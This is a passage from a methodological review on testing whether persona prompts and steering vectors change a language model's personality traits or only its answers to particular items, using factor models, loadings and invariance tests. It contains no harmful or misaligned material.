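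A scale protects its total score from agreement if it has equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, with similar loadings in both sets. In manipulation C, agreement accounts for 1.52 of the 3.8-point rise in the total, because the five forward-keyed items each add 0.38 and the one reverse-keyed item subtracts 0.38. With three items of each kind, these effects would cancel. The best reverse-keyed items avoid negation, so "Keep in the background" is better than "Don't talk a lot". Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items, but they haven't tested this. Reversing it for all items didn't solve the problem.

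Agreement may also vary between personas in the control condition, which distorts the loadings. A method factor allows for this. It is a second latent variable that represents a way of answering, and here it affects every raw answer equally. In lavaan, the model is:

```
trait =~ x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + x6
agree =~ 1*x1 + 1*x2 + 1*x3 + 1*x4 + 1*x5 + 1*x6
trait ~~ 0*agree
trait + agree ~ treated
```

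The last line jointly estimates the manipulation's effects on the trait and on agreement. The data must be the raw answers, because reverse scoring an item also reverses the effect of agreement on it. Without reverse-keyed items, the software can hardly separate the two factors. Six items give six shifts, from which the model estimates two effects, leaving four constraints to test whether the manipulation did anything else.

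The equal effects in the second line are wrong for desirability, so the researcher can replace them with each item's desirability rating, measured from the neutral point. This only works if desirability and loadings differ across items, so the scale needs some statements that are extraverted but unattractive, such as "Talk over other people". If this item and "Make friends easily" both have a loading of 0.7, a one-unit trait effect raises both by 0.7, while a desirability effect raises "Make friends easily" and lowers "Talk over other people". Alternatively, respondents can choose between paired statements matched on desirability. If only extraversion rises, choices should shift towards the extraversion statement in pairs that contain one and should not change in the other pairs.

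A researcher can also test the manipulation on items that were not used to develop it. The researcher estimates the trait effect from the original items, multiplies it by each new item's loading in the control condition to predict that item's shift, and compares the prediction with the observed shift. Some of the new items should contain fewer cues to what they measure and have human answers available for comparison, and none should share wording with the prompt.

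Scales that the manipulation shouldn't affect can reveal a general response style. Other personality traits are imperfect controls because the model may infer them from the prompt. Ratings of ordinary words are less closely related to the prompt. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) used 14 sets of such ratings to separate a model's general tendency towards one end of a scale from its reactions to particular words, which accounted for 4.8–34.0% of the variance. If an extraversion prompt makes a model generally rate unrelated words higher, the prompt has probably changed how the model uses the scale.

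Relations between scales need the same caution. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined seven indirect effects (one variable affecting another through a third) that were absent in the human data, and found four of them to be significant in their simulated employees. A significant path from a prompt through an extraversion score to another score is therefore weak evidence that extraversion mediated the effect.

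Manipulations that target only a response style are probably the most direct control. One prompt could tell the model to lean towards agreeing, and another could use the good-impression instruction of Okada and colleagues. The profile of shifts from each can be compared with that of the persona prompt using T1, which tests whether several manipulations have proportional profiles. If a precise T1 test doesn't reject proportionality between the persona prompt and the good-impression prompt, the items can't distinguish the two.

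If the profiles differ, the researcher can estimate how much each contributes to the shifts caused by the persona prompt. Suppose an agreement prompt adds 0.5 to every raw answer in the six-item example. Regressing manipulation C's shifts on the loadings and on this profile gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.76. Manipulation C therefore raised the trait by 0.6 and also produced about three quarters as much extra agreement as the agreement prompt.

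## What studies of persona prompts show

No published study seems to have fitted a MIMIC model to a persona prompt's effects on questionnaire items or compared those effects with the items' loadings. Researchers have carried out parts of the test, usually while studying another question, such as whether language models can stand in for survey respondents.

### How different prompts reach the items

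A persona prompt can name the trait, describe a person, or list answers the person has already given. Each form gives the model a different way to change an answer without changing the trait, so the choice of anchor items should depend on the form.

A prompt that names the trait may change some answers without changing the trait itself, mostly on items that share its vocabulary, such as "talkative". When the prompt describes a person instead, this can happen on items about anything the model associates with that person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, argue that telling a model to answer as a 65-year-old may also change what it assumes about retirement, health and income. If the model assumes poor health, its rating of "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" may fall for that reason alone.

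When the prompt lists earlier answers, the model can copy the answer to a similar statement. A persona that agreed with "Start conversations" will probably agree with an item about talking to people at parties, whatever the model infers about extraversion in general.

The model may also infer other characteristics of a person, such as gender and politics, from a few answers. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, had five models invent 826 people from answers to a 24-item yes-or-no questionnaire. They then changed the answers to the six items about psychoticism, a trait that covers coldness and disregard for convention, so that every person had the highest possible score. The share of people whom GPT-4o described as non-binary rose from 29% to 89%, and the share with progressive politics rose from 35% to 98%. GPT-3.5 still described almost nobody as non-binary,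 but its share of political centrists fell from 75% to 18%.

These inferences aren't necessarily item-specific effects. If the model also infers progressive politics from psychoticism when it answers as the background personas, the control loadings already reflect that inference. The shifts depart from the loadings only if the manipulation brings in the attribute more or less strongly than differences between the background personas do. Amidei and colleagues compared demographic attributes and scale scores, so their results don't show whether this happens.

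### Nine levels of a total score

Serapio-García and colleagues (*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) first checked the questionnaires with prompts that set no trait level. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related scales under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 background descriptions with five item instructions and five answer formats. Scores on matching scales of the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average for GPT-4o, but the correlations were close to zero for base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

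GPT-4o's extraversion answers also had a Cronbach's alpha of .97. Alpha measures how consistently the items of a scale vary together, and it rises with the number of items. With 60 items, an average correlation of only .35 between items is enough for an alpha of .97, and a scale with several distinct factors can also reach that value. A high alpha is therefore weak evidence for one latent trait. Serapio-García and colleagues examined the factor structure only in an exploratory side analysis.

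They then used adjectives to set each trait to one of nine levels. The prompted level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least .80 in 11 of the 12 models tested this way. Between the lowest and highest levels, the median score moved by an average of 3.67 points in the most responsive model and 0.78 in the least responsive.

These results show that the prompts control the scores. But as with a steering vector applied at several strengths, a total that rises smoothly doesn't show whether the items changed through one trait or separately, however many levels are tested. Scores on other traits often stayed stable, but this is weak evidence for a single trait, because separate effects on each extraversion item would also leave openness items unchanged.

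Serapio-García and colleagues also had four models write social media posts under the same prompts, and used existing software to estimate personality from the posts. These estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. The prompts therefore affect more than questionnaire answers, which makes it less plausible that they act through a variable that governs only personality items.

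The correlation doesn't show that one trait produced both results, because the prompt affects both the answers and the posts. If the prompted level correlates at .90 with the questionnaire score and at .75 with the estimate from the posts, and nothing else connects the score and the estimate, they will still correlate at .90 × .75 = .68, about what the researchers found.

The design would suit a proportionality test if someone analysed the answers by item. The prompts without trait levels could supply control loadings, and the same 50 background descriptions appear at every trait level. The main questionnaire divides extraversion into six narrower traits with ten items each. The adjectives in the study's printed example of an extraversion prompt cover gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level and excitement-seeking. None comes from the researchers' lists for the other two traits, friendliness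 and cheerfulness, so the 20 items for those traits are less exposed to word-matching and might serve as anchors.

If the prompt works through extraversion, the friendliness and cheerfulness items should shift as much as their loadings predict. If they shift much less, the adjectives probably affect the narrower traits separately. A mild level such as "a bit" would suit this comparison best. But the prompt contains the word "extraverted", so the items could also shift as predicted because the model recognizes the construct.

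### Factor structure across personas

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, came closest to running the four-step invariance test. They asked GPT-4o-mini to impersonate British people of a given age and gender, and in three of the four studies also a given ethnicity. Each study used a different questionnaire and about 300 simulated respondents. Among other analyses, they compared simulated men with simulated women, so the manipulation was one word in the prompt.

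The table shows the comparative fit index (CFI) at each step.

| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness of climate change | .827 | about .82 | .640 | .554 |
| Confidence with computers | .954 | .953 | .932 | .931 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | .993 | .995 | .994 | .996 |
| Anxiety about AI | .972 | .970 | .967 | .965 |

For the computer questionnaire, requiring equal loadings hardly changed the fit, but requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by .021, twice the usual limit. The chi-squared value rose from 1,151 to 1,424 with only 19 more constraints. So the word for the respondent's gender changed some answers by a different amount than a change in the latent traits would predict.

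The climate questionnaire has an even larger drop at the scalar step, but its factor model fitted badly from the start, so the drop is hard to interpret. Cipriani and colleagues report full invariance across gender for the simulated data in their abstract, but only two of the four questionnaires meet that standard by the usual limit.

The passes for the two questionnaires about AI are also less informative than they look. The researchers developed these questionnaires by factor-analysing answers from the same simulated respondents, which may have removed items that behaved oddly. And if changing "man" to "woman" has almost no effect on a model's answers about AI, every invariance step will pass without testing anything. A pass is informative only if the trait effect is clearly different from zero, so researchers need to report that effect alongside the fit.

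It is also unclear what produced the factors. Within each gender, the simulated people differed only in age and, in most of the studies, ethnicity. The model also answered each questionnaire in a single string, so the factors may partly reflect consistency with its earlier answers.

Zhang and Ma compared structure across much richer prompts. They built "digital twins" by giving a model information about a real person, ranging from basic demographics to an extensive set of survey responses, and had each twin complete a Big Five questionnaire. They used a network instead of a factor model, with items as nodes and groups of strongly connected items in place of factors. Configural invariance then requires the items to fall into the same groups in each dataset compared, and metric invariance requires each item to contribute to its group with the same strength in each dataset.

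Across different kinds of input to the same model, the five expected groups of items generally stayed intact on one questionnaire, though one of the four models was an exception. On a second questionnaire, the groups mixed items from different traits, but they also did so in real people's answers. Loadings on that questionnaire differed mainly with the least informative prompts.

These comparisons cover the configural and metric steps but leave out intercepts, so they can't distinguish a trait effect from a constant added to certain items. The loadings are also standardised, so they can change when only the spread of the trait changes. A prompt with only demographics provides less basis for differences between personas, which could explain some of the reported differences between prompts.

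A better manipulation would change one attribute and keep the rest of the person fixed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this with their simulated Lithuanian employees. Switching only the employee's role between manager and non-manager moved answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real employees in these roles. Changing education moved answers by 0.33, compared with 0.44 among people, and changing gender moved them by only 0.06.

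This is the paired design the test needs, with 68 items per person, but the reported effects are for subscales, whose averages hide item-specific effects just as total scores do. An effect that matches the human difference isn't evidence of a trait effect either, since the model could have learned separately how managers answer each kind of question.

Their analysis also gives a useful warning about comparing loadings. They measured the similarity of two sets of loadings, a and b, with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

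φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

If a is the loadings and b is the shifts, φ squared is the share of squared shifts that the loadings account for, a summary rejected in the section on proportionality. φ has the same weakness. Researchers usually treat a φ of .85 as fair similarity and .95 as equality, but manipulation C would have a φ of .92 even though its trait effect is only 0.6 and it also adds agreement on every item. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the items to see how high φ would be by chance. On a questionnaire about work engagement, 10 of their 37 models had loadings that matched the human ones no better than shuffled loadings might.

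### Predicting answers on other scales

A trait effect should carry over to new measures, so some of the most relevant evidence comes from questionnaires that the prompt doesn't mention. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used answers from 272 Taiwanese students to seven scales on subjects such as empathy, loneliness, life satisfaction and the Big Five. They put a student's answers on one scale into the prompt and had the model answer the items of the other six, each in a separate call. They repeated this with every scale as the source, using 14 versions of open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

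The larger models reproduced the pattern of human correlations between scales quite well but exaggerated it. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, each increase of 0.10 in the human correlation went with an increase of about 0.15 in the model's correlation. In a smaller check with 50 students, removing the scales' names from the prompt hardly changed this model's results, so it could make the inferences without them.

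A model that simply predicts answers well would also exaggerate the correlations, so the exaggeration doesn't show that the model derives every answer from a few broad traits. Suppose extraversion and life satisfaction correlate at .40 among people, and the best prediction of life satisfaction from the whole source scale correlates at R = .60 with people's actual scores. If the model gives that prediction for every student, its answers correlate with extraversion at .40/.60 = .67. The correlation is higher because the predictions leave out the variation in life satisfaction that the source scale can't predict.

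Hsu and colleagues found that correcting the human correlations for measurement error reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it. Good guessing would still produce some exaggeration after this correction, because people also differ in real ways that one questionnaire doesn't reveal.

They also calculated, for each of 16 subscales, the difference between the models' average activations when the listed answers were high and when they were low, which gives one direction per subscale. In the large instruction-tuned Qwen model, the similarities between these directions resembled the human correlations (r = .66), and similar item wording explained very little of this match. In the corresponding base model, r was only .13, although its answers also exaggerated the human correlations. Either the base model makes these inferences without such directions, or this method fails to find them.

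Hsu and colleagues stress that their results don't show that the directions mediate the answers. The study shows carry-over between constructs but doesn't compare items within a construct. A prompt that lists answers about empathy may affect loneliness items through one trait, several traits, or learned associations between particular statements. To distinguish these explanations, one could change a few of the listed answers and check whether the target items shift in proportion to loadings estimated from the other students.

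### One multiplier or many

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, fitted equations that closely resemble the proportionality rule. They used 57 attributes, including demographics, values and psychological traits, and questions with two possible answers, A and B. For each question, they asked the model to answer as two people who differed in one attribute, such as risk tolerance. The persona effect is the difference between the two people in the log odds of answer A, ln(P(A)/P(B)).

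They then compared effects between two versions of a model, usually one before and one after a stage of training. If x is the effect on a question in the earlier version and y is the effect on the same question in the later one, the prediction is

y = g × x

The multiplier g is called the "gain". In the simpler hypothesis, the gain is the same for every attribute and question. In the more complex one, each attribute has a separate gain for each of three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgements), for a total of 171 gains. Zhou and colleagues fitted both hypotheses on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones, using seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

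A single gain accounted for 64–79% of the squared effects after training. Separate gains improved the predictions in six of the seven pairs, but by at most 3.1 percentage points, and the improvement was statistically significant in only two pairs. In one of those two, the OLMo-3 pair, training on example answers strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type but weakened the effects of gender for all three question types.

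The gain equation multiplies each question's shift before training by a constant, whereas the proportionality rule, shiftᵢ = λᵢ × trait effect, multiplies each question's loading by a constant. Suppose a change in risk tolerance shifts three questions by 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 before training and by 0.8, 1.6 and 0.4 afterwards. A gain of 2 fits perfectly. But if all three questions have a loading of 0.6 on risk tolerance, a trait effect would have shifted them equally. Proportionality therefore fails both before and after training, and training could have doubled three item-specific effects.

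Zhou and colleagues' comparison is closer to T1, the test without loadings. T1 checks whether different manipulations of one model have proportional profiles across the items, while their comparison checks whether one manipulation has proportional profiles in two models. Both can pass even when every effect is item-specific.

Needing many gains isn't evidence against a latent trait either, because attributes can have different gains even if each works through a single trait. For example, risk tolerance might work through one trait whose loadings doubled during training, and religiosity through another whose loadings stayed the same.

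Zhou and colleagues also fitted gains under one prompt wording and used them under another. In all six pairs they tested, gains fitted to the new wording predicted better than the old gains did after a single adjustment for overall strength. The uncentred correlation between the old and new gains was still .97 to .99, but subtracting the average gain lowered the correlation to between .15 and .63. The uncentred correlation, which has the same formula as Tucker's φ, was high mainly because most gains had the same sign.

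Their measurements could be the basis for a real proportionality test. A researcher would replace the questions with items from one scale, offer "agree" and "disagree" as the answers, and estimate each item's loading in log odds from background personas. Log odds are useful here because they have no ceiling. A prompt that raises the probability of agreeing from 95% to 99% adds only 4 percentage points, but it raises the log odds from 2.9 to 4.6.

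### Models trained on a trait score

Researchers can train a model to take a trait level as a number instead of a description in words. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, did this with answers from 15,775 people to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They summarised each person by five trait scores and trained small additions to two open models to turn these scores into changes in the models' processing. They trained on the answers to 30 items and used the other 20 to choose the final version and test it.

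In this design, the number that makes simulated respondents differ is the same number that a researcher would change as the manipulation. Suppose only the extraversion score z varies, and the average answer to item i is some function fᵢ(z). The slope of fᵢ determines the item's loading. Raising z by a small amount δ shifts the answer by roughly

shiftᵢ = slope of fᵢ × δ

The shifts are therefore proportional to the loadings by construction, if the functions are roughly linear. Passing the test wouldn't show whether the model has a single representation of extraversion, because it could have learned each function fᵢ, the response to the number, separately.

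The researchers could test whether the loadings resemble human ones. On the 20 items outside the training set, the average φ was .85 for the smaller model and .87 for the larger one, compared with .99 between two random halves of the human sample. These values are more informative than φ for a single scale, because each item should load on one of five factors and hardly on the other four. The smaller model without any trait information reached only .28.

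Milano and Marocco also gave the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary persona prompts that stated the five scores as numbers or as labels such as "very high". The loadings matched the human ones much less well, with a φ of .46 to .50, or .61 to .63 on a second questionnaire. A model's loadings can differ from human ones and still predict how its own answers shift, so the low φ doesn't mean that the prompts bypassed the traits. But it is further evidence against using human loadings for models, although larger models may match them better.

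To check carry-over, Milano and Marocco gave simulated respondents questionnaires about grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. The trained model's correlations between these qualities and the Big Five traits resembled published human ones, with an average similarity of .87. But a crude rule that links every desirable quality to every desirable trait reached .82, and did at least as well as the model for self-esteem and leadership. When all five traits were entered into one regression, conscientiousness stood out as a predictor of grit and extraversion as a predictor of leadership, as in people. The regression result is better evidence than the average similarity that the model learned more than a general preference for desirable answers.

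Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, trained a similar system on dialogues and on questionnaire answers derived from the target trait scores. On two questionnaires outside the training set, the scores correlated almost perfectly with the targets, with a typical error of 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. They evaluated trait scores, not item shifts, so a researcher would still have to check whether the items for each trait shift in the right proportions.

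A persona experiment can accidentally build in the same proportionality. If the background personas include a label such as "extraversion: low" or "extraversion: high", and the manipulation changes that label, the loadings and the shifts both come from the model's responses to the label. The manipulation will then tend to pass the test even if the model handles each item separately. It has a real chance of failing if the background personas describe jobs, habits and relationships without stating any trait levels.

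## What studies of steering vectors show

A steering vector adds no words to the prompt, so the model can't match "talkative" in an instruction with "talkative" in an item. Item-specific effects are still possible because researchers build the vector from texts that may contain the same words and usually choose it for its effect on a total score.

### How researchers build a trait vector

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) built vectors from average activation differences, using 500 short high-trait statements and 500 low-trait ones per trait. One high-trait statement for agreeableness was "I like to see the best in others".

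Regression on trait scores is an alternative. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters and explain each answer. They used the explanations as character descriptions, recorded the model's activations while it answered ten general questions in character, and fitted

trait score = w · activation + b

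The weights w are the trait vector. Before fitting, the activations of all characters with the same score were averaged. This left at most 41 data points, because ten items answered from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different scores. Since each activation contains thousands of numbers, many directions fit the scores equally well.

### Why one vector need not change one trait

Let h be the activation just before the model answers item i, and Eᵢ(h) the expected answer. Steering adds α times the vector v to h. For a small α,

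Eᵢ(h + αv) ≈ Eᵢ(h) + α × (gᵢ · v)

Here gᵢ is the gradient, a list of how fast the expected answer changes with each number in the activation. The product gᵢ · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The item shift is therefore

shiftᵢ ≈ α × (gᵢ · v)

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses the same approximation for all of a model's output scores. The approximation's error grows roughly with α².

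Each item is a different text, so each has a different gradient gᵢ. The shifts are proportional to the loadings only if gᵢ · v is the same multiple of λᵢ for every item. Neither method of building a vector uses these gradients, so neither guarantees proportional shifts.

Suppose the background personas differ along one direction u in the activations. An item's loading is then λᵢ = gᵢ · u. If the steering vector is ku + w, where k is a number and w is everything else in the vector, then

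shiftᵢ ≈ λᵢ × αk + α × (gᵢ · w)

This has the same form as the MIMIC equation, with αk as the trait effect and α(gᵢ · w) as the item-specific effect. It also has the same anchor problem, because we can choose a different k and change w to compensate.

In a small example, the activation has only two numbers, one for being outgoing and one for agreeing with statements. The personas differ only in the first, so each item's loading is its gradient in the outgoing direction. All three items have a gradient of 0.5 in the agreeing direction. The table shows the shifts for α = 0.5, with the ratio of shift to loading in brackets.

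| Item | Loading | Outgoing vector (1, 0) | Agreeing vector (0, 1) | Mixed vector (1, 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start conversations | 0.8 | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.31) | 0.50 (0.63) |
| Feel comfortable around people | 0.4 | 0.20 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.63) | 0.30 (0.75) |
| Keep in the background (reverse-keyed) | −0.6 | −0.30 (0.50) | 0.25 (−0.42) | −0.20 (0.33) |
| Total after reverse scoring | | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

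The agreeing vector moves every item and raises the total, although it doesn't change how outgoing the respondent is. The mixed vector produces the largest total, so a researcher who picks the vector with the strongest effect would choose it over the pure one. This kind of selection is common; Blas and colleagues, for example, searched all layers and many strengths for the most extreme score.

Steering can also change the scores a model gives to things other than itself. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) steered models with vectors for seven character traits while they graded short written answers. The vectors changed the grades, with effects 2.5 to 3 times larger for English language arts than for science. This suggests adding a control in which the steered model rates a described stranger on the same questionnaire items. If those ratings rise as much as the self-ratings, the vector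 has probably changed how the model rates people in general.

### Comparing vectors built from different materials

Doubling α in the example doubles every shift, so the ratios of the mixed vector become 1.25, 1.50 and 0.67, as unequal as before. So varying α alone can't settle the question, for the same reason that T1 can't detect item-specific effects that grow with the dose.

Blas and colleagues tested 130 combinations of model, trait and direction on open-ended questions. In 89% of them, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variance in the trait score. This isn't evidence of a single trait, and neither is the straight line that Feng and colleagues found, because the first-order approximation predicts a straight line for any vector, including the agreeing one.

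As with prompts, T1 is more informative when the manipulations differ in kind, so it is better to build several vectors for the same trait from different materials. One could come from first-person statements, another from stories that describe people's behavior without naming the trait, and a third from regression on character scores.

Blas and colleagues used a design close to this one. They built one vector from activations on the self-statements and another from activations on "Yes" or "No" answers to whether those statements described the model. The table shows how often each vector had the strongest effect among six methods, counting ties as wins.

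| | Built from self-statements | Built from Yes/No answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120-item questionnaire | 47.3% | 28.6% |
| Open-ended questions about situations | 89.5% | 1.2% |

The vector from Yes/No answers was competitive only on the questionnaire. Blas and colleagues think the activations used to build it encode the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so the vector may have partly changed how readily the model agrees with items. The shifts on reverse-keyed items would show whether it did.

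The contrast on open-ended questions is less clear than it looks because Blas and colleagues scored the responses with a classifier they had trained on the same statements that produced the vectors. This gives an advantage to vectors that make the model write in the style of those statements. They acknowledge that the classifier is biased and used GPT-5.1 as the judge for their later comparison with prompting. In the questionnaire row, the wins of all six methods add up to 169%, so ties were common, perhaps because several vectors pushed scores to the end of the scale.

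The vectors don't need to point in similar directions to pass T1, because only their products with the items' gradients matter. A ten-item scale has only ten gradients, so thousands of directions have no first-order effect on any item. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove more generally that infinitely many vectors can have the same first-order effect on a model's output. Passing T1 therefore doesn't show that a vector is the model's representation of extraversion.

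Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. For five traits, including agreeableness, they compared a mean-difference vector with the main direction of variation in the same activations. The two vectors pointed in very different directions (cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32), yet text classifiers gave similar scores to the resulting texts. But that could also happen if neither vector changed the text much. In another check, they added a perpendicular vector of the same length to the steering vector. For agreeableness in a Qwen model, the addition changed the scores for the next word by 65 units, compared with 76 for the steering vector itself. Evidently, two interventions can have similar scores on one summary measure even when their outputs differ a lot.

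### Reading a trait and changing it

A direction that predicts a trait score well may still be useless for steering. Frising and Balcells showed their model ten statements, five outgoing and five reserved, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. They steered it with vectors from four sources, at strengths from −0.4 to 0.4:

| Source of the vector | Effect on the choices |
| --- | --- |
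| Regression on activations averaged over the prompt | Steady change from reserved to outgoing statements |
| Regression on activations averaged over the model's own answer | More gradual but less reliable change |
| Regression on the activation at the prompt's last token | No reliable change |
| Direction of greatest variance | No reliable change |

The last-token direction failed at steering even though it could cleanly separate outgoing adjectives from reserved ones.

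The successful result may partly reflect shared wording. Frising and Balcells write that five of the ten statements also appear in the questionnaire used to create the vectors, but six match the item list they print, including "I am the life of the party". The character descriptions explained answers to these same items, so the vectors may have picked up their vocabulary. The reported results combine repeated and new statements, so they don't show whether steering worked as well on the new ones.

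Forced choice prevents a tendency to agree from changing the number of chosen statements, which is always five. But choosing one statement means rejecting another, so the items don't have separate shifts to compare with their loadings.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found a similar gap between representation and output. They identified neurons that responded selectively to items about one of the Big Five traits and set the activity of the top 30% to extreme values. A classifier that read the trait from the model's activations then switched to the targeted trait in up to about 80% of cases. When the model had to name the item's trait, its answer switched to the targeted trait in at most about 50% of cases, and often many answers switched to untargeted traits. Changing neurons in a single layer had almost no effect on the model's answer.

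The change in a classifier's reading is therefore a poor substitute for measured item shifts. The task also differs from answering a questionnaire, because these neurons represent what an item is about, not how extraverted the respondent is. To test whether a prompt works through recognition of the construct, a researcher could give the model an extraversion prompt, boost the conscientiousness neurons while it answers extraversion items, and see whether the prompt's effect shrinks.

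A steering vector that works on average may still fail on particular examples. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that a vector's effect varies widely between examples, partly because of simple biases that remained after changes to the training data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links reliability to how closely the activation differences used to compute a vector agree in direction. Across 36 datasets, vectors tended to stabilise with fewer examples on the datasets where steering worked better. Researchers can check directional agreement with little compute and reject a weak vector before collecting questionnaire answers.

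### Questionnaires and other measures

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) measured extraversion in steered models with a questionnaire, responses to situations, and a classifier of writing style. Vectors injected into a narrow band of layers matched or beat the best prompt on situations and style. Injecting them into all layers worsened the questionnaire results. Fine-tuned models did well on the questionnaire but worse on the other two measures.

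In their emotion experiments, two vector methods produced the intended emotion in open-ended text at similar rates (73% and 75%). But when the steered model had to choose its current emotion from a list, it chose the intended one in 2% of cases with one method and 99% with the other. The method with the 2% rate injected vectors into all layers, but it also used different training texts, so the layers may not be the only cause of the difference.

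A result of 2% is well below chance. The vector may have interfered with how the model answers multiple-choice questions, so the failure doesn't show that the model's emotional state stayed the same. A questionnaire can likewise miss a real trait effect when steering disrupts how the model selects an answer.

Blas and colleagues found that their vectors gave the most control in open-ended text, whereas Frising and Balcells saw little effect there. This is probably because Frising and Balcells changed only the last token of the input, while Blas and colleagues changed the activation at every generated token. The effect weakened when Blas and colleagues injected the vector less often. A questionnaire answer is only one token long, so a single injection may be enough to change an answer but not a paragraph.

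### When the prompt already describes a person

The paired design in this reference requires steering to still have an effect when the model is given a background persona. Frising and Balcells found that a description of an extraverted character cancelled the effect of steering. The model chose the same statements at every α, including negative values that should have made it more reserved.

This doesn't rule out the design, because the intervention was at only one token and a choice between statements can hide a small shift in probabilities. But a pilot study should check that steering still changes the expected answers when a persona is present. If it doesn't, estimating the loadings with personas and the shifts without them would compare two different situations.

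### What a shift of 0.1 can show

In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented the 50 items of an IPIP questionnaire one at a time and reversed the scores of reverse-keyed items. They compared prompting, a mean-difference vector and a new method, and the table shows results for the first two. Drift is the average absolute change in the other four traits.

| | Llama, vector | Llama, prompt | Qwen, vector | Qwen, prompt |
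| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion: target shift | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Extraversion: drift | 0.225 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Neuroticism: target shift | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Neuroticism: drift | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.625 |
| Average of five traits: target shift | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Average of five traits: drift | 0.115 | 0.455 | 0.085 | 0.525 |

Each trait has ten items with one whole-number answer each, so a shift of 0.1 for Llama is a net change of one point across the ten items. That is too small to test proportionality. We could detect smaller shifts from the probabilities of the answer options.

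The vector caused less drift than the prompt, but this was partly because its overall effect was smaller. Per point of target shift, the average drift in Llama was 0.38 points with the vector and 0.41 with the prompt. The difference was larger in Qwen, at 0.43 points with the vector and 0.60 with the prompt.

Even zero drift wouldn't show that the vector changed only one trait, since effects can cancel within a total. In the standard 50-item questionnaire, agreement raises the extraversion score on five items and lowers it on five, so a uniform increase in agreement doesn't change the total. For neuroticism, agreement raises the score on eight items and lowers it on two. Adding 0.5 to every raw answer would therefore raise the neuroticism score by 0.3, not far below the shift of 0.4 in Qwen.

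Blas and colleagues report a different measure of off-target change, which was 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B. It is an average of absolute correlations, although they describe it as the movement of other traits per unit of steering. A trait that rises steadily by only 0.05 points can have a correlation near 1, so the measure doesn't show how far the other traits moved.

The new method of Liu and colleagues converts a text description of the trait into stored entries that the model can attend to at selected layers, instead of using a steering vector. It is therefore closer to a hidden prompt. Its average target shift was 0.98 in Llama and 0.40 in Qwen. Because the entries come from words, word-matching could again explain the shift.

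### When a steered model stops giving valid answers

Strong steering can make a model produce text with no usable answer. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model reason about realistic situations and choose a response. They compared a mean-difference vector with their own method, which steers along a single feature from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler directions). The trait score is the share of valid answers that indicate high neuroticism. The last column shows the possible range of that share across all situations, depending on what the invalid answers would have been.

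| Condition | Valid answers | Trait score | Possible share in all situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 95.9% | .21 | .20 to .24 |
| Vector, towards neuroticism | 14.1% | .93 | .13 to .99 |
| Vector, away from neuroticism | 28.3% | .13 | .04 to .75 |
| Feature, towards neuroticism | 96.1% | .44 | .42 to .46 |
| Feature, away from neuroticism | 94.4% | .10 | .10 to .15 |

The lower end of each range is the trait score multiplied by the share of valid answers, and the upper end adds the share of invalid answers. The vector seems to raise neuroticism from .21 to .93, but its range includes values below the control score. For the feature, too few answers are invalid to change the direction of the effect.

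Zhang and colleagues used only one vector strength, α = ±2, so a lower strength might have kept more answers valid. Their extraversion results also suggest that this strength was too high. The score fell from .45 in the control to .30 with the positive vector and .14 with the negative one, whereas the first-order approximation predicts changes in opposite directions. Both scores would still be below the control if every invalid answer were counted as extraverted, so missing answers don't explain why both fell.

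Missing answers can even produce a false pass on the proportionality test. Suppose half of the personas have a trait level of −1 and half have +1. Steering doesn't change the answers the model gives, but it makes the model fail to give a valid answer to 80% of the items for low-trait personas and 20% for high-trait personas. The average trait level behind the valid answers rises from 0 to 0.6. Items with loadings of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6 then appear to shift by 0.48, 0.24 and −0.36, exactly in proportion to their loadings.

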